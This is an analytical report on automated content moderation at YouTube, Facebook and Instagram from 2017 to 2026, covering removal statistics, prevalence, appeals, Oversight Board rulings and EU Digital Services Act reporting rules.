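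The violative view rate has roughly halved since the pandemic, to between 0.08% and 0.09% at the end of 2024. Most of the fall came between the second and third quarters of 2021, which seems too abrupt to be a real improvement in moderation. Google says it regularly refines how it calculates the rate, but YouTube's public log of changes to the report has no entry that explains the drop.

The log does explain some other breaks in the figures:

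- In November 2019 YouTube stopped counting a small number of removals made for legal reasons, beginning with the second quarter of that year.
- In June 2020 it corrected the appeal totals, which had included appeals against other penalties such as age restrictions. It also corrected the reinstatements for the last quarter of 2019. The appeal and reinstatement counts for that quarter in the table are the ones first published, so the 22% is approximate.
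- In May 2024 it reduced the reinstatements for the third quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483 because of a software bug. The table uses the lower number.

None of these corrections is large enough to produce the jump in 2020 or the later fall in successful appeals. Small differences between neighbouring quarters may not reflect real changes, partly because uploaders have 30 days to appeal and many cases run from one quarter into the next.

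### YouTube's account of its process today

YouTube's help pages now state that "in the majority of cases" a trained reviewer evaluates what the software flags before YouTube takes any action. If that is accurate, acting without prior human review, the central feature of the emergency arrangement, is no longer the normal practice. YouTube's California reports for 2023 are less definite, stating that after software detects a possible violation, moderators "may review the content to confirm the decision". This could describe a check that comes after the removal, or one that often does not happen.

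Even the firmer version of YouTube's statement is only about flags, and most removals could still be automated if most flags go to a person. Suppose software flags 20 million videos in a quarter. It removes 8 million of them by itself and sends the other 12 million to reviewers, who clear 9 million and remove 3 million. People have then checked 60% of the flags, which is consistent with YouTube's statement, but software alone decided 73% of the 11 million removals.

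In its published answers, YouTube names two kinds of video that its software removes automatically, spam and re-uploads of material that reviewers have already judged. It also allows automatic removal in other cases where it is highly certain. Spam accounted for only 1% of individual video removals at the end of 2024. Outsiders can't count the re-uploads, because YouTube files them under the same reason as the original video where it can, which spreads them across the other categories.

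The share of removed videos that came down before anyone watched them fell from 65% at the end of 2019 to 55% at the end of 2024 and 38% in the third quarter of 2025. Removal by software alone at upload should raise that share, so the fall slightly supports YouTube's account. The evidence is weak because software can also remove a video long after its upload, and the 2019 figure covers only videos that software had flagged.

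YouTube promises that a person reviews every video flagged by users before removing it. If it does, the quarterly figures for 2026 are consistent with an automated share of removals anywhere from almost nothing to 98.6%. A narrower answer has to come from YouTube's EU filings, because platforms' reports there list decisions made solely by automated means separately. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares these decisions across companies.

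## What Facebook and Instagram reported from 2017 to 2026

Facebook, like YouTube, reported how it found rule-breaking posts but not what share software removed without human review. In the spring of 2020, after the reviewers went home, Facebook's actions against hate speech more than doubled, while its actions against posts about suicide and self-injury fell by almost half.

### Hate speech

The table follows hate speech on Facebook, which Meta now calls hateful conduct.

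| Quarter | Proactive rate | Content actioned | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2017 | 24% | – | not yet published |
| Jul–Sep 2019 | about 80% | 7 million | not yet published |
| Oct–Dec 2019 | about 80% | 5.7 million | not yet published |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 89% | 9.6 million | not yet published |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 95% | 22.5 million | not yet published |
| Jul–Sep 2020 | 94–95% | 22.1 million | 0.10–0.11% |
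| Oct–Dec 2020 | 97% | 26.9 million | 0.07–0.08% |
| Jan–Mar 2021 | – | – | 0.05–0.06% |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | – | 5.8 million | – |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | – | 3.4 million | – |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | – | 1.2 million | – |

A dash means the row's source gives no figure, though Meta may still have published one. The figures for 2017 and the end of 2020 come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), a press-call transcript that covers the last quarter of 2020 despite its title. Those for 2019 come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and those for the next three quarters from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). The prevalence figure for early 2021 is from Glenday's *Hate speech comprises 6 of every 10,000 Facebook views despite improvement*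 (2021). The counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission* and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025).

Later editions revise some figures. Facebook first reported the proactive rate for the third quarter of 2020 as about 95%, then gave it as 94% three months later. Revisions of this size don't change the overall pattern.

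The rate rose because Facebook found far more hate speech itself, not because user reports led to fewer removals. Multiplying the rates by the counts shows that, of the items Facebook acted on, the number it found first rose from about 4.6 million in the last quarter of 2019 to about 21 million in the second quarter of 2020. The number users reported first barely changed, going from about 1.1 million to between 1.1 and 1.2 million.

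Instagram's proactive rate for hate speech started lower than Facebook's and rose faster, from 45% in the first quarter of 2020 to 84% in the second and about 95% in the third. Instagram acted on 808,900 pieces of hate speech in the first quarter, 3.3 million in the second and 6.5 million in the third, an eightfold increase.

Rosen attributed the increase to better technology. In the first quarter Facebook had extended its automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved its English detection, and in the second it automated more in English, Spanish and Burmese. Reporters pressed him on this in an August call (Facebook, 2020), and one asked whether people stuck at home had posted more hate, as French campaign groups were saying. Rosen repeated that automation explained the increase, and said that prevalence, the measure needed to answer the question, would be ready for the next report.

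Facebook's first figure for the prevalence of hate speech covered July to September 2020, after the jump in removals. Without a figure from before the pandemic, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from more hate speech, how much from better software and how much from a greater willingness to let software remove posts. The rules were also changing. Facebook removed over 7 million items of harmful COVID-19 misinformation from Facebook and Instagram between April and June 2020, and it banned Holocaust denial in the last quarter of the year.

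Prevalence then roughly halved in six months. On the February 2021 call, Facebook attributed the drop mainly to changes in its News Feed rather than to the extra removals. The company had become better at using signals, such as the predicted chance of a violation or users hiding a post, to show suspect posts to fewer people. A post that few people see adds little to prevalence even if it stays up.

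By October 2021, press reports based on leaked documents described Facebook's hate speech technology as inadequate. In response, Facebook cited prevalence, a measure it said it published so that people could judge how much hate speech users saw. This was a better defence than the 97% proactive rate, which does not measure how much hate speech the company missed.

The increase in removals did not last. Facebook acted on 5.8 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024, almost exactly as many as in the last quarter of 2019 and about a fifth of the number at the end of 2020. The decline came before Meta cut back its scanning in January 2025. Users may have posted less hate speech, or Meta may have become more cautious about removing it.

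### Where the loss of reviewers showed

Facebook acted on 1.7 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. The drop may not have been entirely due to the missing reviewers, because the count had already fallen from at least 2.5 million in each of the last two quarters of 2019.

The drop did not show in the proactive rate, the share of the content Facebook acted on that it found before users reported it. For suicide and self-injury, that rate stayed at about 98% while the number of actions nearly halved.

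In March, Zuckerberg had promised to put more people than before on this work. The result suggests that the full-time employees who took it over could not replace the contractors' capacity, though the count alone doesn't show how much harm followed. Facebook said it prioritized the most dangerous material, such as live video, and interrupting one live broadcast may do more good than removing a hundred old posts. Prevalence doesn't show the amount of harm either, because Facebook gave only an upper limit of 0.05% for this category.

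Facebook published no prevalence figures for two other kinds of content, violent images and adult nudity, for the second quarter of 2020 because its reviewers were removing posts instead of labelling samples. These categories therefore lacked the best measure of missed violations in the months when the company had expected to miss more.

On the August call, a reporter from Protocol asked why software that could remove so much hate speech struggled with child abuse and self-harm, when those ought to be easier to recognize. Rosen answered mostly that reviewers were working from home, and Facebook did not want them looking at graphic material with their families around.

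The software also needed reviewers' decisions. In these categories, people made the harder judgements, and matching tools then removed identical or nearly identical copies. If each reviewer's decision to remove an image lets software remove nine copies of it, 100 fewer such decisions mean 1,000 fewer removals, even if the software works as well as before.

As reviewers returned, the numbers recovered in most of the affected categories, as Rosen's November report shows.

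| Content actioned | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 15 million | 19.2 million |
| Bullying and harassment, Facebook | 2.4 million | 3.5 million |
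| Hate speech, Facebook | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Facebook's hate speech count stayed flat over the same months, which fits the view that its hate speech removals no longer depended much on how many reviewers were working. The other counts in the table are harder to interpret. Facebook later said that its third-quarter child-safety count was unusually high because users had shared a piece of viral content that it removed. The count dropped in the fourth quarter, partly because the spike had passed and partly because of a fault in the software that matches copies. Someone looking only at the counts could have mistaken either change for an effect of staffing.

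Detection of bullying moved quickly from people to software in 2020. In the second quarter, Facebook found 13% of the bullying content it acted on before users reported it. The rate rose to 26% in the third quarter and 49% in the fourth, when new classifiers took account of the post that a comment replied to. Earlier software had made little use of this context, although a comment such as "This is great news" may be kind under a birth announcement and cruel under a death notice.

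In November 2020 more than 200 moderators published an open letter to Facebook through Foxglove, a British legal campaign group. They objected that Facebook and its contractors had ordered them back to the office during the pandemic, and asked for hazard pay and for home working wherever possible. They also argued that Facebook needed them back because its automated moderation had failed, removing legitimate speech and leaving up dangerous posts, including posts about self-harm. The moderators had an interest in showing that software could not replace them, but Facebook's own figures for the spring support their claim about self-harm, and Rosen had already conceded that the company relied heavily on people for this work.

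### A single queue

In August Rosen said Facebook had changed how it chose which posts its reviewers would see, which went beyond covering for absent staff. Software now ranked all the posts waiting for review in one list, whether they were reported by users or flagged by software. Rosen said this would mean "more content being initially actioned by our automated systems".

A live video of someone in danger ranked near the top of the list, as did a written post implying that its author was about to attempt suicide. But with a combined ranking, a user's report no longer ensures that a person will review the post. Suppose reviewers can check 100 posts a day and used to divide their time equally between reported and flagged posts. If 80 of the 100 highest-ranked posts in the combined list are software flags, reviewers check only 20 reported posts instead of 50. The other 30 wait, and if more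 urgent posts keep arriving, reviewers may never get to them, in which case they stay up unless software acts on them.

This is probably a better use of reviewers' time if the ranking is good, since the most harmful posts may have no reports. But the ranking can repeat the errors of the classifiers it relies on. If the software underestimates the severity of an insult because it handles the dialect badly, the post is less likely to be removed automatically and less likely to reach a person who would understand it.

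The word "initially" means that a person could have looked at the post later, for instance after its author objected, though Facebook was not always offering appeals at the time. An automated removal also does not always depend on the software's own judgement. Rosen used "automation" partly to mean applying one reviewer's decision to many similar posts, in which case a person judged the original but not the copies. He did not say how many removals were of each kind.

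Facebook had said in March that its change was temporary, but it did not say the same of the redesign. According to Rosen, who had no exact numbers, most reviewers were working again by August, largely from home. Even so, he wrote that Facebook would "continue using technology to prioritize" what people reviewed. He described the redesign as work "already underway" that the pandemic had sped up. That is plausible, because Facebook was ranking suspected terrorist content in 2018, but he did not say when the company would have finished the redesign without the pandemic.

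Rosen also said that Facebook could not let the technology "go entirely on its own". Reviewers still had to measure how well it worked and supply new examples as users changed how they wrote. This arrangement shifts reviewers' work from routine decisions toward checking and training the technology.

### The January 2025 cutback

In January 2025 Meta limited its proactive scanning to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would rely more on users to report a post before it acted. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said scanning for everything had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored". Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result of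 the change.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of the millions of items the company was removing each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake, not counting large spam attacks. Meta responded by switching off automated systems that made too many errors, raising the thresholds of others, and in some cases requiring more than one review before a removal. It made an exception for teenagers and continued to proactively hide content such as bullying from them.

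Meta reported that both content actioned and proactive rates fell across a range of rules in the first quarter of 2025, but did not state in its summary how far the rates fell. Proactive rates should fall when a platform stops looking for certain posts, because users will have reported most of those it still removes.

Hate speech removals fell steeply. Facebook acted on 3.4 million items in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, and on 1.2 million in the third. Instagram's count fell from 7.4 million at the end of 2024 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Facebook's total for that quarter was about the same as the number of items that users had reported before Facebook found them in late 2019. This is consistent with Meta having almost stopped looking for hate speech itself, but doesn't prove it, because Meta had also changed its rule to allow some posts about immigrants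 and LGBTQ people that it would previously have removed.

An Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, about the 79% fall on Facebook. He agreed that the figure was roughly right but would not say whether the new approach explained the whole fall. According to Information Age, he told the commission that the earlier, proactive approach had been "the gold standard" but carried a significant risk of over-enforcement.

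Some other declines depend on which quarter is used for comparison. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million items of spam, half the 730 million of the previous quarter but only 16% below the 436 million of a year earlier. It removed 1 billion fake accounts, down from 1.4 billion the previous quarter but up from 631 million a year earlier. Both counts vary with how active spammers are, so neither is good evidence about the effect of the January decision.

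Meta's proactive rate stayed high where the company kept scanning. In the first half of 2026, it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express's *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026).

### Did users see more harmful content?

Throughout 2025, Meta said that prevalence had stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. The higher figure was about half the 0.14–0.15% that Deccan Herald's *Hate speech content decreasing on Facebook, Instagram* reported for the third quarter of 2021.

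Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the clearest exception.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | higher, no figure in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples |
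| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The second-quarter entry comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and the latest from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate has roughly tripled since the end of 2024. Meta says part of the increase comes from a change in labelling, so users probably did not see three times as much violence. But Meta also said that its efforts to remove fewer harmless posts by mistake caused the rise in the second quarter and part of the rise in the first, so people did see more harmful posts in this category as a result.

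Prevalence has a different weakness for hateful content, because it counts only views of posts that break Meta's current rules. When Meta permits a kind of insult it used to ban, views of that insult drop out of the estimate, so prevalence can stay level while users see more of what they would call hate.

This may partly explain why outside groups report a much worse picture. According to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The two findings could both be correct, because the Center counted comments it considers hateful, while Meta's figure is a share of all views and is based on its own rules.

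Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026) describes a more direct test of how Instagram handles user reports. Researchers from the Anti-Defamation League and an affiliate that campaigns among shareholders reported 150 accounts and 103 posts as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, about 7% of the total. In 20 cases it replied that it did not have the capacity to review the report. The researchers chose the items and judged them by their own standard, so the 7% isn't an error rate for Instagram. But however hate is defined, the 20 replies mean that some reports got no review, which is a serious problem now that Meta depends on user reports.

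In a similar case on a small scale, the royal commission heard that Meta at first found no violation in at least four antisemitic posts that appeared on Facebook during the hearings, then removed them when asked to review them again.

### Half-yearly reports and AI-labelled samples

Meta published its enforcement figures every quarter from August 2020 until the end of 2025, and has published them twice a year since 2026. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed the change to growing regulatory work, including the half-yearly reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from very large platforms. The new editions still break the data down by quarter, so the series continues. But readers may now wait more than half a year to learn what happened in January, and a sudden change like that of March 2020 would take longer to show up.

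In March 2026, Meta announced the use of AI to measure prevalence. AI could label far larger samples than people can, which would make estimates for rare violations less uncertain. It would also avoid a repeat of 2020, when Facebook could not spare the people to label samples.

The software used for measurement may miss the same violations as the software used for enforcement. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 views are of rule-breaking posts, and 5 of those 20 are of a coded insult that both systems misclassify as a harmless joke. The enforcement software leaves the insult up, and the measurement software doesn't count it as a violation. Meta would then publish a prevalence of 0.15%, although the true figure is 0.20%. Human labellers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the software. Meta did not say in its announcement whether people would check the AI's labels.

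In its first report after the announcement, Meta put the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta credited large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with closing gaps in enforcement. But if AI also began to label the samples in this report, as Meta had announced, some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. A change in labelling can have an effect of that size. In late 2025 Instagram's figure for the same category went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to new training and workflows for the people who label the samples.

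### The claim that under 0.1% was wrong

In December 2025 Meta reported that people had produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter, and that it had removed less than 1% of them, including less than 0.1% removed by mistake. Meta put its precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means that about one removal in ten was wrong.

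Both statements can be true because they divide the same mistakes by different totals:

**Share of all content wrongly removed = share of content removed × share of removals that were wrong.**

Most people never post anything that a platform would consider removing, so the first term on the right is tiny, and the product is tiny too, no matter how carelessly the platform removes posts.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports Meta's own numbers: more than 36.5 million wrongly flagged items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 53 million in total. At error rates of around 10% and 13% respectively, that implies roughly 490 million removals. To estimate how much error the claim would allow, the calculation below takes "hundreds of billions" of items to mean 200 billion, the lowest number that fits the phrase.

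| Share of removals that are wrong | Wrong removals | Share of all content |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, close to what Meta reported | 53 million | 0.03% |
| 25% | 123 million | 0.06% |
| 40% | 196 million | just under 0.10% |

Meta could truthfully have said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content even if four in ten of its removals were mistakes. The figure in the first column is the useful one for someone whose post was removed.

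Meta announced that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and later that it had cut them by more than 75% on a weekly basis. If these figures are based on counts of mistakes, the counts would have fallen even without better accuracy, because Meta was removing less. For example, if a platform removes 1,000 posts a week and 160 of those removals are wrong, its error rate is 16%. If it then cuts removals to 250 a week with the same error rate, it makes 40 mistakes, which is 75% fewer.

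Precision is the better evidence, and it suggests a more modest improvement. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implied that 10% to 20% of removals were wrong. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means error rates of about 9% and 8%. The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate left out spam attacks and the current measure covers only what Meta calls "the majority" of its enforcement actions.

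In the summary of its March 2026 update, Meta repeated the 0.1% claim and left out the precision percentages. It also said a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongly flagged items for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. Based on the figures above, mistakes could have more than tripled for the whole quarter and the 0.1% claim would still have been true.

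## What happened to appeals

An appeal against an automated removal can restore a post and also reveal a mistake the platform would otherwise have missed. Posts with very high classifier scores skip the review queue. If a harmless post scores 0.97 and its author doesn't appeal, a person will see it only if staff sample it. Without that review, the classifier gets no example of its mistake and will probably give the next such post a similar score.

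A successful appeal can correct the software only if the platform passes the result back to it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Facebook set up to hear users' appeals, found a case where this did not happen. A reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and software removed copies of it across the platform. According to the Board's 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

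### Facebook's appeals in 2020

Facebook warned users in March 2020 not to expect a second review. The data Rosen published in August include the number of items users appealed.

| Rule (Facebook only) | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3.6 million | 2.2 million | 95,900 |
| Adult nudity | 2.8 million | 2.3 million | 12,600 |
| Hate speech | 1.0 million | 1.3 million | 30,000 |
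| Bullying and harassment | 697,400 | 552,700 | 570 |
| Violent and graphic content | 608,600 | 481,300 | 670 |
| Terrorism | 235,900 | 180,100 | 330 |
| Organized hate | 191,700 | 232,900 | 640 |
| Drug sales | 165,300 | 122,400 | 28,800 |
| Firearm sales | 150,500 | 109,200 | 41,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | 72,900 | 56,000 | 40 |
| Suicide and self-injury | 57,600 | 21,400 | 10 |
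| Total | about 9.6 million | about 7.6 million | about 211,000 |

The table matches figures to rules in the order of Facebook's list. The result agrees with EFF's first-quarter figure for terrorism and is close to the hate speech figures in ADL's *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact*.

Appeals fell by 97% between the first and second quarters of 2020. For hate speech, Facebook received about 135 appeals for every 1,000 items it acted on in the first quarter and just over one per 1,000 in the second. At the earlier rate, the 22.5 million hate speech actions in the second quarter would have led to about 3 million appeals. Instagram recorded no appeals that quarter, while YouTube continued to accept them.

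Rosen said Facebook "couldn't always offer" appeals. Appeals over drug and firearm sales fell much less than other appeals, so Facebook may have kept the option available in more of those cases, but Rosen did not explain the difference.

Users who could not appeal could still tell Facebook they disagreed. In a July statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*, the company promised to monitor this feedback to improve accuracy. In August, Rosen wrote that Facebook had reviewed many of these cases after all and restored posts where appropriate.

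A platform learns less from a click on "disagree" than from a decided appeal, because nobody has yet checked whether the user is right. But many clicks together can be a sign of a faulty rule. If 1 in 100 users normally object to removals under a rule, and one week 20 in 100 do, staff have a reason to examine it. If they find a fault, they can restore thousands of posts at once.

That spring, Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organized hate, all without an appeal, possibly through bulk corrections. In the first quarter, it had restored 199,200 terrorism posts in total. Facebook received only 330 terrorism appeals in the second quarter, so users' ability to appeal doesn't explain the 533,000, although EFF concluded that it did after comparing the figure with Instagram's much lower one. Meta counts a post as restored without an appeal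 when someone else's appeal over the same content succeeds or when staff find the error first. A few corrections could therefore account for most of the 533,000, but Facebook did not say what they were.

Instagram had no appeals in the second quarter and restored few items. It restored 70 of the roughly 389,000 items it removed as terrorism that quarter, down from 690 in the first. For child nudity and sexual exploitation, EFF reports 16,200 successful appeals in the first quarter and 10 restorations in the second. If even 1% of Instagram's second-quarter terrorism removals were mistakes, it left about 3,800 wrongly removed items down.

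### When appeals returned

Rosen's reports on the third and fourth quarters of 2020 gave no date for the return of appeals. ADL found 41,000 appeals over hate speech in the third quarter, still about 3% of the number at the start of the year. In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook said users could often either request a review or state their disagreement.

In the *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, published in February 2021, Rosen (2021) expected the pandemic to limit Facebook's reviewing until a vaccine was widely available. That month the company also said anyone could appeal a nudity removal and have a reviewer look at it, except where COVID-19 had reduced its capacity. So appeals were back for at least one rule almost a year after the switch, but human review of them was not guaranteed.

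Appeal volumes had more than recovered by early 2024. The Oversight Board reports over seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024 alone, compared with 1.3 million on Facebook in the first quarter of 2020. The two figures may not be comparable, because Facebook and Instagram together acted on about 13 million items of hate speech in the last quarter of 2024, or 4.4 million a month, fewer than the appeals reported for February. Either February was exceptional or the Board's figure includes appeals that Meta counts differently in its enforcement reports.

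### The breast cancer post

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image as part of a national breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with short captions in Portuguese, and five showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's rules generally banned such pictures but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post anyway, without human review.

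The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board, which selected the case on 1 December. Facebook restored the post within days, but the campaign month was over. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook learned of the mistake only through the Board. It is unclear from the ruling whether a person at Facebook had reviewed the first appeal.

Facebook asked the Board to drop the case because it now agreed with the user. The Board refused, reasoning that Facebook could otherwise avoid independent review by correcting each mistake after the Board raised it. Facebook also argued that only the outcome mattered, not whether software or a person had made the decision.

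The Board rejected that too in its ruling of 28 January 2021. It accepted that platforms need software to detect possible violations, and that fast automated removal may be necessary for child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. But it found that relying on software that interprets context poorly, without human review, leads to too many removals. Because the rules treat male and female nipples differently, the Board expected the mistakes to affect mostly women.

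Meta, then still called Facebook, replied on 25 February.

| What the Board recommended | Facebook's reply |
|---|---|
| Detect text on images better, so that such posts stay up | Agreed to improve its models and use more human review when they are unsure |
| Tell users when software made the decision | Would test the effect of telling them |
| Let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person | Would keep assessing the balance between people and software |
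| Publish automated removals under each rule and the share reversed after human review | Needed more time to find the right measure |
| Continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals | No separate answer |

The fourth recommendation was for Facebook to provide the figures missing from its reports. Facebook objected that many decisions mix human and automated work, for example when a reviewer removes one post and software then removes identical copies. That complicates the count, but Facebook could have reported such copies separately.

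Facebook and the Board also disagreed about the cause of the mistake. The Board thought the software had failed to recognize the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Facebook denied this and said its software did take text on images into account. It could not exempt all posts with those words, because some people added them to forbidden pictures to evade detection. Facebook said the main difficulty was that the classifier had few examples to learn from, because Instagram had very few breast cancer posts compared with nudity that broke the rules.

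This explanation weakens another of Facebook's claims, that it typically automates removals only when software is at least as accurate as reviewers. Suppose 100,000 nude pictures break the rules and another 100 are allowed because they are about breast cancer. Software that removes all of them is 99.9% accurate even though it gets every cancer post wrong. Reviewers who recognized every cancer post but made mistakes on 1% of the others would be less accurate overall.

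Meta changed Instagram's detection in July 2021. Its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) estimates that over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent reviewers 2,500 items that software would previously have removed. Meta does not report how many of them the reviewers left up. The problem persisted, and Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) describes a similar later case that refers back to the Board's call for an audit.

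### When software also decides the appeal

After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which software removed content from Israel and Gaza. One of the removed posts contained video of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The Oversight Board found that software removed the post because of its classifier score and then rejected the user's appeal on the same basis. No person reviewed either decision. Such an appeal is unlikely to correct the mistake, because the same score leads to the same decision. It also provides no new example for training the classifier.

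The Board returned to the problem in June 2026, in its first case about a permanently disabled account. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban but criticized Meta for acting on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who had lost their own accounts and doubted that anyone had read their appeals.

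The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) sets out principles rather than formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. It states that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs the same information through the same automated process again. It also states that users should be able to give written reasons and that platforms should tell them what part automation played.

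Under the principles, platforms should use better AI for reviews and prioritize human reviewers for "edge cases", especially where one violation is enough to close an account. The principles don't call for a person to decide every appeal. In 2021, the Board wanted human review to be available for any appeal against an automated nudity removal. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the 2026 decision and promised to review what it called the recommendations.

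### What EU law requires

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The article has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Rejecting an appeal on a classifier score alone, as in the Al-Shifa case, would break this rule if the appeal were a complaint under the Act. The first decision can still be fully automated, so the rule helps only users who complain.

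Article 20(6) also leaves open how much the employee has to do. It sets no minimum time for a review and does not require the employee to open every post. An employee might read the post and the user's reasons and decide without seeing what the software concluded, or might approve the software's proposed answers to complaints fifty at a time. A platform using the second method could argue that it has "supervision". The Act's preamble supports a stricter reading, because it refers to human review where platforms use automated means, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own.

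### The case against human review of every appeal

Human review is expensive at this scale. If reviewers spend one minute on each appeal and work six hours a day, 21 days a month, a platform needs about 930 of them to handle seven million appeals a month under that one rule. At five minutes per appeal, it needs more than 4,600. Delay also harms users, as when the Brazilian user's post was restored only after the campaign.

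Reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer made the original error over the Colombian cartoon. In a case about a speech in Pakistan's parliament, two of Meta's reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the same video, and specialists had to settle it. Gizmodo describes an experiment published in January 2020 in which Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. Moderators removed only about half. This is weak evidence of the reviewers' accuracy because the researchers judged for themselves which posts broke the rules. In 2021 Meta defended using software in appeals by repeating its claim that automated removals are typically at least as accurate as those made by reviewers.

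An appeal can correct a mistake only if the second review can reach a different decision from the first. Suppose software and reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers are no worse on the posts the software got wrong. Reviewers would then catch 90% of the software's mistakes, while running the same software again would catch none. In practice the gain is smaller, because posts that software gets wrong are often hard for people to judge too. The user's explanation can help with those. In February 2024, eight in ten people who appealed hate speech removals used a new option to add context, and a third of those said the post was a joke. Some may not have been telling the truth, but the classifier did not have this information when it made the first decision.

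How much human review helps also depends on how many of the appealed removals were wrong. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and reviewers decide 90% of the cases correctly.

| Wrong removals among 1,000 appeals | Errors if every appeal fails | Errors after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 not restored + 90 wrongly restored = 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 not restored + 50 wrongly restored = 100 |

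In the first case, the reviewers do a lot of work without reducing the number of errors, though a platform might still prefer the new errors to the old ones. In the second case, they prevent 400 errors. YouTube's 50% reinstatement rate in the spring of 2020 was close to the second case. Facebook stopped offering most appeals in the same quarter.

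## What EU disclosures show about decisions made without a person

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to publish the kind of figures on automated removals that the Oversight Board requested from Facebook in 2021. Platforms must record whether software found a post and, separately, whether software decided what to do with it. Their 2020 reports covered only the first.

### The reporting duties

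Article 17 requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts a post as illegal or against its rules. The statement must mention any use of automation. Under Article 24(5), the platform must also send a copy, with personal data removed, to a public database "without undue delay". The European Commission has run this database since September 2023. In separate fields of each entry, the platform reports whether detection was automated and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

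Platforms also publish periodic totals in the reports required by Article 15. According to the European Commission, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Article 42 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year, break accuracy down by official EU language, and state how many moderators they have and which languages those moderators work in.

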